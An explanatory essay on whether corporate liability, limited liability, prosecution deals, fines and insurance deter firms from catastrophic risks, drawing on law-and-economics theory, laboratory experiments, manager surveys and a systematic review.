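# Do shareholder losses and limited prosecution deter firms from taking catastrophic risks?

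## How the law makes a company pay for harm to outsiders

Corporate liability law holds a company, and sometimes the people who run it, responsible for harm to others, though executives seldom stand trial. The consequences are mostly financial. Victims sue for damages, regulators impose fines, and prosecutors strike deals in which the company pays and promises to reform. If these costs are large enough, shareholders lose their investment.

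A common defence of this arrangement is that it makes companies careful before any harm occurs. This is easier to believe when a company can afford the damage than when the possible harm is far larger than everything it owns. Companies in the second position include the operator of a nuclear plant near a city, the banks whose losses spread through the economy in 2008, and, on some accounts, the frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models). Whether fines and lost investments restrain such companies is surprisingly hard to test.

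### A company worth less than the damage it can do

In *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, Simkovic (2018) imagines a nuclear power operator with $100 million in assets, whose plant could make large parts of a city uninhabitable. The neighbours have no say in how much the operator spends on maintenance, and nobody pays them for living with the danger. Economists call this kind of uncompensated cost to outsiders an externality. Simkovic cites estimates that the known harmful externalities of business amount to perhaps 5 to 20 percent of GDP a year.

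Suppose the accident does $1 billion of damage, and the victims sue and win. They can collect only the operator's $100 million, because limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but owe nothing more for its debts or harms. A billionaire who invested $50 million loses that and keeps the rest of their fortune. The other $900 million of damage falls on the people who lost their homes, or on whatever government decides to help them.

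Abolishing the rule would not fully solve this problem, since most shareholders could not pay for damage to a large city either. A firm or person with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause is judgment-proof, and the part of any penalty it cannot pay has no effect on it. Simkovic points out that a disaster costing $120 million and one costing $120 billion are the same to an operator interested only in profit, if either would take everything it has. Such an operator could gain by skimping on maintenance that would only make an already ruinous accident less severe.

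Criminal fines are also limited by what the company can pay. In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee (1981) gives the example of a company that has $10 million and could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% chance of being caught. To cancel the expected gain, the fine would have to be $12.5 million, which is more than the company has. A court can threaten a human offender with prison instead, but it can't imprison a company. Coffee calls the resulting problem the "deterrence trap".

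The money within reach can also shrink before anything goes wrong. Profits that the operator pays out as dividends leave the company, and although the law allows courts to recover some payouts afterwards, Simkovic finds that they have read the defences so broadly that recovery from small investors is unlikely. Banks that lend to the operator look after themselves in advance, through higher interest or through collateral that puts them ahead of accident victims in the queue. (Lenders enjoy limited liability too, in a sense. As Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, observe, they also risk no more than they put in.)

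The law keeps limited liability because investors like it and companies need investors. Without it, each shareholder's exposure could depend on how rich the other shareholders were, and shares would be harder to trade. Hansmann and Kraakman wrote in 1991, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, that the rule had prevailed for more than a century, and that people generally acknowledged it encouraged excessive risk-taking but conventionally accepted this in exchange for help raising capital. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as a negligent accident, for which the victim can sue.) Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, calls it a subsidy for business investment, funded by creditors, including accident victims. Simkovic likens it to an insurance policy with no upper limit and no premium. The comparison is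 useful because insurers have long worried about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss.

### From a quiet settlement to prison

One of the milder outcomes for a company is a settlement without admission, in which it agrees to pay or to change its conduct without conceding that it broke the law. A civil fine is money the company owes the government for breaking a rule, and it does not create a criminal record. Cases often end in both a settlement and a civil fine.

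American prosecutors also have two kinds of deal that stop short of a conviction. Under a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they file no charges so long as the company keeps its terms. Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), they file charges but drop them if the company meets the terms for a set period, usually two or three years according to the campaign group Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed about 150 of these deals. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) describes DPAs as typically filed in court with the charges, while NPAs usually stay in the files of the Justice Department and the company. Both kinds of deal generally require the company to pay money and improve its compliance programme (the internal rules and checks meant to keep staff within the law), and sometimes to hire an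 outside monitor at its own expense. Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, prosecutors should also include an agreed statement of facts wherever possible, which makes later denial much more awkward than after a settlement without admission.

Prosecutors also offer these deals in cases where people have died. *Deferred and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (2021), an essay in the Systemic Justice Journal, describes the 2010 explosion that killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in West Virginia. Massey had hidden more than 300 safety violations from government inspectors. The Justice Department offered the company an agreement instead of criminal charges.

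Prosecutors' caution about charging companies is usually justified by the case of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed, with the loss of thousands of jobs, after it was indicted and convicted for destroying records related to its client Enron. Defence lawyers also take the threat of indictment seriously. Cleary Gottlieb's *A Playbook for Corporate DOJ Investigations* repeats the phrase "corporate death sentence" for an indictment, because a charge alone can lead to civil suits, debarment (exclusion from government contracts) or the loss of an operating licence. Large firms seem to benefit most from prosecutors' caution. For fiscal years 2004 to 2009, GAO counted 1,659 corporate prosecutions and 94 agreements to defer or forgo prosecution at the regional US Attorneys' offices. The Justice Department's Criminal Division, which handles more of the big multinationals, had 38 prosecutions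 and 44 agreements.

A company can now avoid prosecution without even signing an agreement with prosecutors. On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice announced a single policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Unless there are aggravating circumstances, it will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and puts things right. The company must still give up its gains and compensate victims (The Washington Times, 2026). A company that falls short of these conditions may still get an NPA of under three years and a recommended fine reduction of 50 to 75 percent. The severity of the harm can count as an aggravating circumstance, so a firm that causes a catastrophe might not qualify.

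Besides these deals, a company can plead guilty or be convicted at trial, and it can lose the licence that a bank or a power plant needs to operate. No judge orders a shareholder wipeout, which is the fall of a company's share value to zero or near it through failure, bankruptcy or government takeover. It happens when the bills, or the losses from customers and lenders leaving, exceed what the company is worth. The remaining consequences fall on individuals: fines on managers, prison, and clawback, in which the company takes back pay it has already awarded.

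| Consequence | Who bears the cost | What reaches the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement without admission | Present shareholders, or an insurer if the policy covers it | Money, if the victims are the other party |
| Civil fine | Present shareholders; creditors too if the company fails | Usually nothing, since the government keeps it |
| NPA or DPA | Present shareholders, who also fund the reforms and any monitor | Restitution, if the terms include it |
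| Guilty plea or conviction | Present shareholders; staff and customers if the business shrinks | Restitution, if the court orders it |
| Shareholder wipeout | Whoever holds the shares that day, then creditors; the public if the state steps in | A claim on whatever assets remain |
| Loss of licence | Shareholders, creditors, staff and customers | Nothing, and the company has less left to pay claims |
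| Personal fine or pay clawback | The manager, unless the employer or an insurer makes it good | Usually nothing; clawed-back pay returns to the company |
| Prison | The manager; the public pays for the cell | Nothing |

Shareholders who have already sold hardly appear in the middle column. Suppose the nuclear operator skimps on maintenance for five years and pays out the savings as dividends. An early investor sells in year four, and an accident in year five wipes out the buyer's investment. Had the buyer known about the skimping, he would have offered less for the shares, and the seller would have borne part of the risk through the lower price. But the people closest to the business tend to see such risks most clearly. The sellers keep their gains, and managers keep the bonuses they collected in the good years unless someone claws them back.

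Coffee calls the wider problem "overspill": people who did nothing wrong end up bearing any fine large enough to matter. In a later article, Coffee (2022) says society must choose between holding executives responsible for the acts of others, which American legal tradition resists, and holding shareholders responsible, whose losses are capped by limited liability. Large institutions now own much of the stock market, however, and Coffee (2021) expects that the threat of high penalties would push them to act. He adds that cash fines today seem mainly to raise the share price, which would suggest that shareholders are relieved by them.

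### Paying victims, punishing wrongdoers, preventing the next disaster

People who say that a company "paid" for a disaster may be referring to compensation (the victims got their money back), punishment (the wrongdoer suffered as it deserved), or deterrence (the prospect of paying makes companies behave more safely).

A loss can deter a company without compensating the people it harms. If the operator's plant becomes worthless and its shares go to zero, the shareholders lose $100 million, but none of it goes to the neighbours because the value has been destroyed. Yet a board that saw this coming might well have paid for the maintenance. Conversely, a public fund that paid every victim in full and charged the operator nothing would give the operator no financial reason to be careful. Criminal fines do charge the company, but most go into a federal Crime Victims Fund, which supports victims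 of crime in general, and the people this particular company hurt have no special claim on it.

Corporate criminal law has less to do with moral punishment than its language suggests. According to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), the legal scholar Alschuler held that blaming a corporation makes no more sense than blaming a dagger or a fountain pen, and another scholar, Darryl Brown, wrote that corporate criminal law "operates firmly in a deterrence mode." If Brown is right, the case for corporate criminal law depends on whether it deters.

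Specific deterrence is the effect of a penalty on the later conduct of the firm or person punished. General deterrence is the effect of a penalty, or the threat of one, on everyone else who might do the same. In its guidance, the Department of Justice claims both effects for corporate charges. It says that charges may change the culture of the charged company, and that other companies in an industry with widespread misconduct are likely to reform when they see one of them prosecuted. It also says that prosecuting individuals may provide the strongest deterrent. These are statements of policy, and the guidance cites no data for them. Deterring catastrophes depends mostly on general deterrence, because a penalty cannot improve the later conduct of a company that a disaster has already destroyed.

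### Dangerous and perfectly legal

Massey deliberately broke the law by hiding violations from inspectors, and prosecutors know how to pursue that kind of conduct, whether or not they choose to. Much catastrophic risk involves no deliberate lawbreaking. The operator's board could, for example, read an honest engineering report, decide to do only the legal minimum of maintenance, and file every form on time. It may be taking a terrible risk with other people's homes, yet it may have committed no crime.

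Under the doctrine that the Justice Department applies, a company is criminally liable for illegal acts that its employees and agents commit within the scope of their duties and at least partly for its benefit. In general, then, someone must have broken the law. Many offences also require that the person acted knowingly or willfully, which Coffee thought especially hard to prove in safety and environmental cases because they depend on judgment. Participants can justify each step to themselves without ever consciously deciding to break a rule.

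Civil law covers more cases than criminal law. Victims can usually sue if the company was careless, and under strict liability they don't have to prove carelessness, only that the company caused the harm. Strict liability would cover the operator's lawful bet, but victims could still collect no more than $100 million plus any insurance.

### Why nobody can simply count the disasters that did not happen

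If a hundred plants each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster in any year, a penalty that halved that risk would be a major policy success. It would raise the chance of a decade without a disaster from about 37 percent to about 61 percent. Such a decade would be unremarkable with or without the penalty, and no one could point to an accident that the penalty had prevented.

Researchers therefore study things that happen more often, such as repeat offences, pollution or spending on safety. Each of these measures has its own problems. Official records include only detected offences, and Coffee argued that most corporate crimes are easy to conceal; for example, the buyer of a toxic product may never learn of the hazard. An increase in convictions could mean more crime or better detection.

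Comparing punished firms with unpunished ones is even worse, because prosecutors choose whom to punish. In GAO's summary of their guidelines, a less serious offence, a cleaner record and more cooperation all favour an NPA or no case over prosecution. If companies with NPAs reoffend less often than convicted ones, the agreements may have worked, or prosecutors may have given them to companies that were going to behave anyway. In 2009 GAO found that the Justice Department had no measure of whether its agreements worked. GAO suggested tracking whether a company reoffends and whether it carries out the terms, and the department agreed to develop measures. Such tracking would help assess specific deterrence, but not the effect on companies that prosecutors never charged, where most of the benefit ought to be.

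The best available way around the selection problem is a natural experiment, in which a change in law or circumstance affects some firms but not similar ones, and researchers compare how the two groups behave. If a court ruling suddenly makes parent companies in one region liable for their subsidiaries' pollution, and those subsidiaries then spend more on filters than similar ones elsewhere, the ruling is a likely cause. Researchers need enough firms and enough ordinary events to compare, so the method works better for studying leaks and filters than for studying an accident that forces a city to evacuate.

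## What economic theory predicts

Economists mostly analyze deterrence in terms of prices. A company that has to pay for the harm it does can compare the cost of prevention with what it expects to pay. For this to work, the payment has to match the harm, and the company has to be able to afford it.

### The right price for a harm

The standard modern treatment of deterrence is *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else.

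Suppose a company gains *g* from an act that does harm *h* to other people, and has a probability *q* of having to pay a penalty *f*. The company goes ahead if *g* is greater than the expected penalty, *q* × *f*. Society wants it to go ahead only if *g* is greater than *h*. The two tests agree when *q* × *f* = *h*, so the right penalty is

*f* = *h* / *q*

If a company's spill does $10 million of damage, and investigators trace such spills to their source one time in four, the penalty should be $40 million. With a penalty of only $10 million, the company would expect to pay $2.5 million, and it would go ahead with a spill that saved it $3 million.

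In their dictionary entry "Law, Public Enforcement of", Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Becker's equations mostly deal with the simpler case in which punishment is certain and the fine equals the harm. He adds in a footnote that the fine should be larger when an offender might escape conviction, which he sees as the justification for triple damages in antitrust cases.

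Becker's penalty matches the harm, so it still permits an act whose gain exceeds the harm. Coffee instead calculates the fine, $12.5 million, that cancels the offender's expected gain.

In theory, the penalty for an accident should equal the harm divided by the probability that the company is made to pay for it. The probability of the accident itself is left out of this calculation because it reduces both the expected harm to society and the company's expected payment. The chance that the company escapes payment afterwards reduces only the expected payment, so the penalty has to be higher to make up for it.

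Becker also argued that governments could save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. In the simplest version of the theory, the best fine is therefore the largest possible, which is everything the offender owns. Even that fine may be too small to deter the offender, a problem Coffee later called the deterrence trap. Becker accepted that when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, the state also needs prison or other punishments.

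### When the harm is larger than the company

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens at that point. His model has an "injurer", which may be a person or a company, that chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, although each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises

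*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

An injurer with assets *y* can lose no more than *y*. If it cares only about average outcomes (economists call this being risk neutral), it minimises

*x* + *p(x)* × min(*y*, *h*)

where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of the two amounts. An injurer that can pay for the harm faces the same sum as society and takes the right amount of care. One that can't will stop spending too early, because it counts only the part of each avoided loss that would have been its own. Shavell proves that care falls as assets fall, and that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all.

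Becker's rule doesn't solve this problem, because a court that raises the fine from *h* to *h* / *q* still collects only *y*. If the injurer pays only with probability *q*, its expected loss after an accident is even smaller, at *q* × *y*.

This limit on losses also affects whether a company enters a dangerous business. Shavell notes that a utility may build a nuclear plant only because it can lose no more than its assets.

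### A safeguard that shareholders would refuse

A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the gap. A company whose shares are worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1,000 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5%.

The safeguard reduces the expected harm from $10 billion a year to $5 billion, so society gains $5 billion at a cost of $2 billion. But the shareholders can lose only their $100 billion. The safeguard reduces their expected loss from $1 billion a year to $0.5 billion, so they decline to spend $2 billion on it.

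The same sum gives different answers for different stakes:

| What the company would lose in a disaster | Yearly value of the safeguard to the company | Does it pay $2 billion for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The full $1,000 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| $800 billion, if it has to pay half the time | $2 billion | Breaks even |
| $400 billion, if it always has to pay | $2 billion | Breaks even |
| $100 billion, the value of its shares | $0.5 billion | No |
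| A $5 billion settlement | $25 million | No |

If the directors expect to survive the disaster with a $5 billion settlement, halving the risk is worth about one-eightieth of what the safeguard costs. (Strictly, the $2 billion is slightly cheaper than it looks, because in a disaster year the company would have lost that money anyway. With risks this small, the correction is about $10 million.)

If the worst possible accident did $50 billion of harm, halving the risk would be worth the same $250 million a year to the shareholders as to society. A company could therefore have an excellent record on ordinary accidents and still refuse to spend money on preventing one whose harm would be many times the company's value.

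A negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it took too little care, closes some of the gap. The safeguard would then remove the company's whole liability instead of halving it, so the break-even stake would drop from $400 billion to $200 billion. This is why Shavell finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability. But the $100 billion company would still refuse the safeguard. A negligence rule also requires courts to know which safeguards are adequate, and a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the remaining risk, here $5 billion of expected harm a year.

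Polinsky and Shavell describe another way around the problem: punishing the dangerous act without waiting for harm. The state could fine the company for every year it operates without the safeguard. The safeguard costs shareholders $1.5 billion more than it is worth to them, so any fine above $1.5 billion would be enough to make them want it. If inspectors caught the omission only half the time, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion, which a $100 billion company could still pay.

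But the regulator has to know about the danger and the safeguard, and Simkovic argues that people inside an industry usually learn of new dangers first. Many tobacco company scientists believed in the 1950s that smoking was harmful, but in 1999 the industry was still publicly denying that anyone had proved it.

### Making the company buy insurance

Insurance could supply the money that the company lacks. If the law required the company to insure the full $1,000 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $10 billion a year without the safeguard and $5 billion with it. The company would then spend $2 billion on the safeguard to save $5 billion in premiums.

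The company would then pay $7 billion a year in total. If the business earned less than that, the company would close it, and on these numbers that would usually be the right decision.

Insurance capped at $10 billion gives shareholders much less reason to install the safeguard. Installing it lowers the premium from $100 million to $50 million. Even if we add the $500 million that shareholders save on their own exposure, the total saving is about $550 million, and they still refuse to install it.

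Companies that could owe more than they own have little reason to buy full liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 might owe $100,000, so 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that the person would never have borne. Shareholders in the $100 billion company would pay at least $5 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of at most $1 billion.

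Compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful. The premium falls only if the insurer can tell that the company has become safer. If the insurer can't tell, a company with full cover has no financial reason to be careful, and in Shavell's model it takes no care at all. In his example, a utility worth $200 million must buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. It might then skip inspections and staff training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk.

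*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds a second problem with cover when insurers can't observe care. An accident that creates a $1 million liability will ruin a person with $200,000, with or without $500,000 of cover. But after paying a $30,000 premium, the person has only $170,000 left to lose, and so takes less care. Requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets may be better in such cases. However, this shuts out some companies that could easily pay for the harm they do on average. An example from Shavell's earlier paper is a chemical plant whose expected losses are only $100,000, although a bad accident could cost several million.

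Whether insurance makes companies safer therefore depends on what insurers do. They can inspect premises, make the customer bear the first part of any loss, insist on safety standards before offering cover, and refuse claims from customers who broke the terms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, notes that scholars have found some insurers doing these things well and others underpricing risk to win customers or encouraging box-checking. Trout, who works at an AI underwriting company, thinks insurers could help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt bystanders, where ordinary market pressure is weak.

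For the largest harms there is another obstacle. An insurer with less than $1,000 billion is judgment-proof too.

### Gamblers and owners of everything

Besides letting shareholders ignore losses that fall on others, limited liability can make them prefer a riskier project to a safer one that is worth more. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling described this effect for companies that borrow.

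Suppose a company must repay lenders $60 million next year. It can choose a safe project that returns $100 million, which leaves $40 million for shareholders, or a gamble that returns either $160 million or nothing, with equal odds. The gamble returns only $80 million on average. But shareholders would receive either $100 million or nothing, an average of $50 million, so they prefer it. The lenders' expected repayment drops from $60 million to $30 million.

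A share in a company with debt works like an option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price that the holder can let lapse. Shareholders keep whatever the company is worth above its debt, and they can walk away if it is worth less than it owes. A wider spread of outcomes therefore makes the good outcomes more valuable to them without making the bad ones any worse for them.

Lenders can guard against this in the terms of the loan, but people who live near a dangerous plant have no such contract.

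The $100 billion company might, for example, be able to launch a product that would earn it $3 billion but add one percentage point to the chance of the $1,000 billion disaster. Shareholders would gain $3 billion and lose $1 billion in expectation, so they would approve. The expected loss to the rest of society would be $9 billion, minus whatever the product is worth to its users. If the company were in trouble and worth only $10 billion, its shareholders would lose just $0.1 billion in expectation, so the gamble would be even more attractive to them.

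Investors who own shares in hundreds of companies lose little when one fails, so they have little reason to restrain its risk-taking. But a large enough disaster would also damage the other companies in their portfolios. Armour and Gordon made this argument about big banks in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014).

Suppose that $400 billion of the harm in the example fell on other listed companies. Investors who own the whole market would then have $500 billion at stake. The safeguard would save them $2.5 billion a year, so they would want the company to buy it. They would want this as long as the harm to the rest of their portfolio exceeded $300 billion.

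A company's share price does not reflect the losses it causes at other companies. Armour and Gordon conclude that managers who try to maximise that price can act against the interests of most of the company's shareholders. Even investors who own shares in every company have no financial stake in a death or a ruined home that does not affect any company's profits.

### Reaching the people who decide

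A fine on a company works only if it changes what somebody inside the company does. In the simplest case, a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will supervise its staff and adjust their pay to reduce that harm, according to Polinsky and Shavell. In this case it also doesn't matter whether the state fines the company or a manager, because the company can reimburse a manager who is fined, or cut the manager's bonus if the company is fined.

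This no longer holds when somebody can't pay. If the state fines only the manager, and the fine is more than the manager owns, the manager and the company together pay less than the full fine. In that case, the state should fine the company.

A company can punish its staff only financially, by cutting their pay or firing them. A manager who has $2 million and can cause $1 billion of damage may not be deterred by this, even if the company could pay the full $1 billion. Polinsky and Shavell think threatening the individual with prison may be worthwhile in such cases. The problem is worse in a catastrophe, because neither the company nor the manager can pay for the damage.

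Prison is expensive for society, so in theory courts should use fines first and add prison only when the offender cannot pay more and the harm is serious enough. Longer sentences may add little deterrence. If disgrace and shock make the first year in prison much worse than the tenth, a likely short sentence deters more than an unlikely long one with the same expected time in prison.

Companies are also expected to police themselves, and heavy fines can discourage them from doing so. Arlen and Kraakman analysed this problem in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Suppose employees commit ten offences a year, and the government discovers two and fines the company $100 million for each, or $200 million in total. The company then sets up a compliance department, which prevents five of the offences but keeps records that lead prosecutors to three of the other five. The company now pays $300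 million, even though it has halved the number of offences.

A lower fine for companies that monitor and report would solve this. In the example, the reduced fine would have to be under about $67 million for each offence, and lower still to offset the cost of the department. This is the main theoretical argument for rewarding self-reporting with a deferred prosecution agreement.

The reward for owning up can be small compared with what the company expected to pay. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a company with a 20% chance of a $100 million fine would own up in exchange for a certain fine of just under $20 million, with almost no loss of deterrence. They are warier of settlements in general, which weaken deterrence because companies agree to them only when they expect a trial to be worse. The government could offset this by setting higher penalties.

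### Managers have more to lose than their shares

The strongest objection to this pessimism is that managers, not shareholders, run the company, and managers can't spread their careers across hundreds of employers.

A chief executive who owns $50 million of the $100 billion company, or 0.05%, bears $1 million a year of the safeguard's cost. The safeguard cuts the chance of losing her shares by half a percentage point, which is worth $250,000 to her. If she thinks only about her shares, she refuses the safeguard for the same reason as everyone else.

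But a disaster would also cost her job and her reputation, and possibly her freedom. If she values these at $150 million or more, she buys the safeguard. For this particular safeguard, the other things a manager could lose have to be worth at least three times the manager's shares. A salaried executive with a modest holding may well meet that test, while a founder with a $10 billion stake almost certainly won't. (A manager who dreads losing most of her wealth at once would need less persuading than this arithmetic suggests.)

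Concern for their careers may not deter executives enough. Even without the safeguard, an executive who stays for five years has about a 95% chance of leaving before any disaster. If her bonus depends on annual profits, the safeguard's $2 billion cost reduces it every year. She also has to believe that the annual chance of disaster is 1%. Polinsky and Shavell note that only the penalty people expect can influence them, and Trout lists overconfidence among the reasons companies take too little care.

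Liability can also be too heavy. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of being wrongly punished can discourage useful work or push companies into wasteful precautions.

Even accurate liability can close a worthwhile business if the company doesn't receive all the benefits it creates. The fully insured company in the earlier example pays $7 billion a year for the safeguard and the premium. If it earned $5 billion before those costs, and its customers gained another $4 billion that it couldn't charge for, it would shut down, and society would lose a net benefit of $2 billion a year.

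### What the evidence could confirm or contradict

The theory gives several predictions that researchers can check, and some of them conflict:

1. When the law puts more of a company's or its parent's money at risk, spending on safety should rise. Raising fines beyond what the company can pay should make no difference.
2. Companies with few assets or heavy debts should take less care than richer ones in the same business. Simkovic also expects companies to shield their assets most often where they can push the largest losses onto outsiders.
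3. Settlements that are small compared with a company's value should do little to change its conduct, or its competitors'.
4. If executives' own wealth makes them cautious, the banks whose executives held the most stock should have taken fewer risks before 2008. If the option effect is stronger, those banks should have been no safer, or even riskier.
5. Personal penalties should change decisions that fines on the company do not, and executives should respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.
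6. Companies should report more of their own misconduct when reporting earns a lower penalty, and less when the evidence they uncover mainly increases the fine.

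## Experiments, surveys and interviews with decision-makers

Economists have tested these predictions in laboratory experiments that put people in charge of a risk and vary what they stand to lose, using small sums of money. Criminologists have described offences to managers and asked whether they would commit them. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor, spent years asking convicted executives what they were thinking when they committed their crimes.

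### Paying to prevent an accident

In a laboratory, researchers can see exactly what each person spends on safety, which courts and regulators often can't see in a company. *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) compared negligence with strict liability. In theory, the two rules lead to the same amount of care if the legal standard is right. According to *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013), participants under negligence in that experiment mostly kept to the standard over 35 rounds. Participants under strict liability spent too much on care in the early rounds and too little in the final ones.

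Nobody in that experiment played the victim, and the accidents were not especially large compared with what participants had. Angelova and colleagues added both real victims and harms too large for the person responsible to pay for.

They recruited 192 undergraduates at the University of Jena in Germany, who earned €8.65 each on average for an hour. The students first did sums to earn their starting money, so that they would think of it as their own, and the two worst performers in each group of 32 had to leave. The rest played in pairs. One member of each pair, the injurer, had 40 tokens, worth about €6.70. In each of five rounds there was a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out the other member's money, and the injurer could pay one token to cut that chance to 1%. (Everyone chose as if they were the injurer, and learned their real role only afterwards.)

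In some sessions, the injurer owed nothing after an accident. In others, the injurer had to compensate the victim, either after every accident (strict liability) or only if the injurer hadn't paid for the precaution in that round (negligence). The victim had either 30 tokens, which the injurer could always repay, or 50, which was more than the injurer ever had. The table shows how often students paid for the precaution.

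| Rule | Harm of 30 tokens | Harm of 50 tokens | Theoretical prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% | 100% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% | 100% |

Liability made students more careful, though by much less than theory predicts. Liable students were not significantly more or less careful when the harm exceeded what they could pay. This fits the prediction that injurers ignore any loss beyond their assets.

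But the experiment couldn't show whether capped losses make people careless. The precaution cut the risk by four percentage points, so under strict liability it was worth its one-token price to anyone with more than 25 tokens to lose, and the students always had at least 35. They were all like the company in the earlier example worth more than $400 billion, which buys the safeguard, and none were like the $100 billion company that refuses it.

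Jacob, Lambert and Garcia (2022), in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, ran an experiment in which two firms jointly caused a harm. Each firm could spend money to reduce the harm but might be unable to pay its share of the damage. As theory predicts, insolvency led firms to spend too little on safety.

The Jena students paid for the precaution about half the time even when they owed the victim nothing. After allowing for random mistakes, Angelova and colleagues' estimates imply that about 41% of these students preferred to pay. Students who rated themselves as more selfish paid less often when they faced no liability, but selfishness made no clear difference when they did face it. The liability rules therefore seem to have worked mainly on the more selfish students.

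Liability may also change how much people care about harming others. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Law and Norms*, found that introducing a liability rule made participants give more weight to other people's uncompensated losses, even when the rule was too weak to deter. If companies behave the same way, capped liability does more good than the theory predicts. The Jena experiment provides some evidence of the opposite effect. In its second half, students who owed nothing paid more often when the harm was larger, but liable students did not. Angelova and colleagues suspect that liability crowded out concern about the harm.

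The experiment differs greatly from decisions made in a boardroom. Showing consideration for the victim cost a student in Jena one token, or about 17 cents, and the victim was sitting in the same laboratory. The students had no shareholders. Directors have to guess at the risks they take, but the students knew the exact odds and had an on-screen calculator for working out the risk over the remaining rounds.

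### What managers say they would do

Managers are a better sample than students, but researchers can hardly ask them to commit a real offence. In a vignette study, researchers give each manager a short story about an offence, vary its details at random, and ask how likely the manager would be to do the same. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) used two stories, one about ignoring an order from an environmental agency and the other about deliberately releasing a toxic substance into a local waterway at three times the permitted level. The varied details included the state of the industry, whether a superior had ordered the act, and how the company policed itself.

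The most effective deterrents were credible legal penalties and the prospect that people who mattered to the manager, including business associates, would find out. Both the likelihood of this informal discovery and the severity of its consequences made a difference, so the result doesn't show that certainty matters more than severity. It supports the argument that managers have more to lose than their shares. Disgrace among colleagues presumably hurts a manager just as much when the company can't pay for the damage.

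Managers also respond to what the company could gain. Simpson and her co-authors cite earlier vignette studies in which managers were more willing to fix prices, pay bribes or break environmental rules if the act would save the firm a lot of money or give it an edge over foreign competitors. They also cite research that found that managers, especially middle managers, tend to obey orders to break the law. Penalizing the person who carries out an illegal order may therefore do little unless the person who gave it is penalized too.

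Participation in the 2013 study was low. The researchers contacted 48 manufacturers; three agreed to circulate the survey, and one later withdrew. The remaining two, a steel company and a paper company, provided 70 usable respondents. For a second sample, the researchers wrote to 7,292 people who made environmental decisions in a wide range of organisations, and about 12% of those who could have received the letter logged in. If ethical companies were more likely to participate, the answers would understate how willing managers are to break the law.

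Managers may also not act as they say they would. Simpson and her co-authors cite research that found a reasonable correlation between intentions and behaviour, but they acknowledge that critics question it. In *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?*, Simpson, Garner and Gibbs (2007) compared legal sanctions with regulators' attempts at persuasion. Their company-level data were less encouraging than the survey, with little evidence that either approach deterred violations.

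### The Campbell review

The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy, released the first such review of corporate crime deterrence in 2014. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible studies of laws, punishments and regulation. Many lacked the data needed for a comparison, and the reviewers obtained 159 effect sizes (measures of how strongly an intervention was related to offending).

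They averaged only results that measured similar things in similar ways. This gave 25 averages, most based on fewer than ten studies. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

The table has the main averages for companies, from studies that didn't follow them over time. Positive numbers mean less offending. The two results columns use different scales, so numbers can't be compared across them.

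| Intervention | Average correlation (95% interval) | Average difference between groups (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Too few studies | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04), 5 studies |
| Punishment, such as fines or prosecution | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18), 10 studies | 0.20 (−1.10 to 1.50), 5 studies |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.06), 18 studies | 0.87 (0.44 to 1.30), 8 studies |
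| Several interventions combined | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.22), 6 studies | Too few studies |

Punishment alone had no reliable effect on companies. The average correlation was even weaker for individual offenders, at 0.03, so these results don't support the prediction that penalties work better on people than on firms.

Regulatory policy appears very effective in one set of studies and ineffective in the other. The reviewers write in their summary that none of the company-level results for regulation was significant, which doesn't match the 0.87 they report. They speculate that heavy regulation may make some companies defiant. A simpler explanation is that inspectors go more often to plants that already have problems, which would make inspections look harmful even if they worked.

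Combined interventions worked best, with small but significant effects on both companies and individuals. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

Criminologists often ask whether the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Inspections mostly raise the chance of detection, so if they clearly deterred more than fines, that would suggest certainty matters more. The review can't settle the question, partly because the results for inspections conflict. The reviewers also counted the likelihood of prosecution as punishment, together with fines and jail sentences, so their averages for punishment mix certainty with severity.

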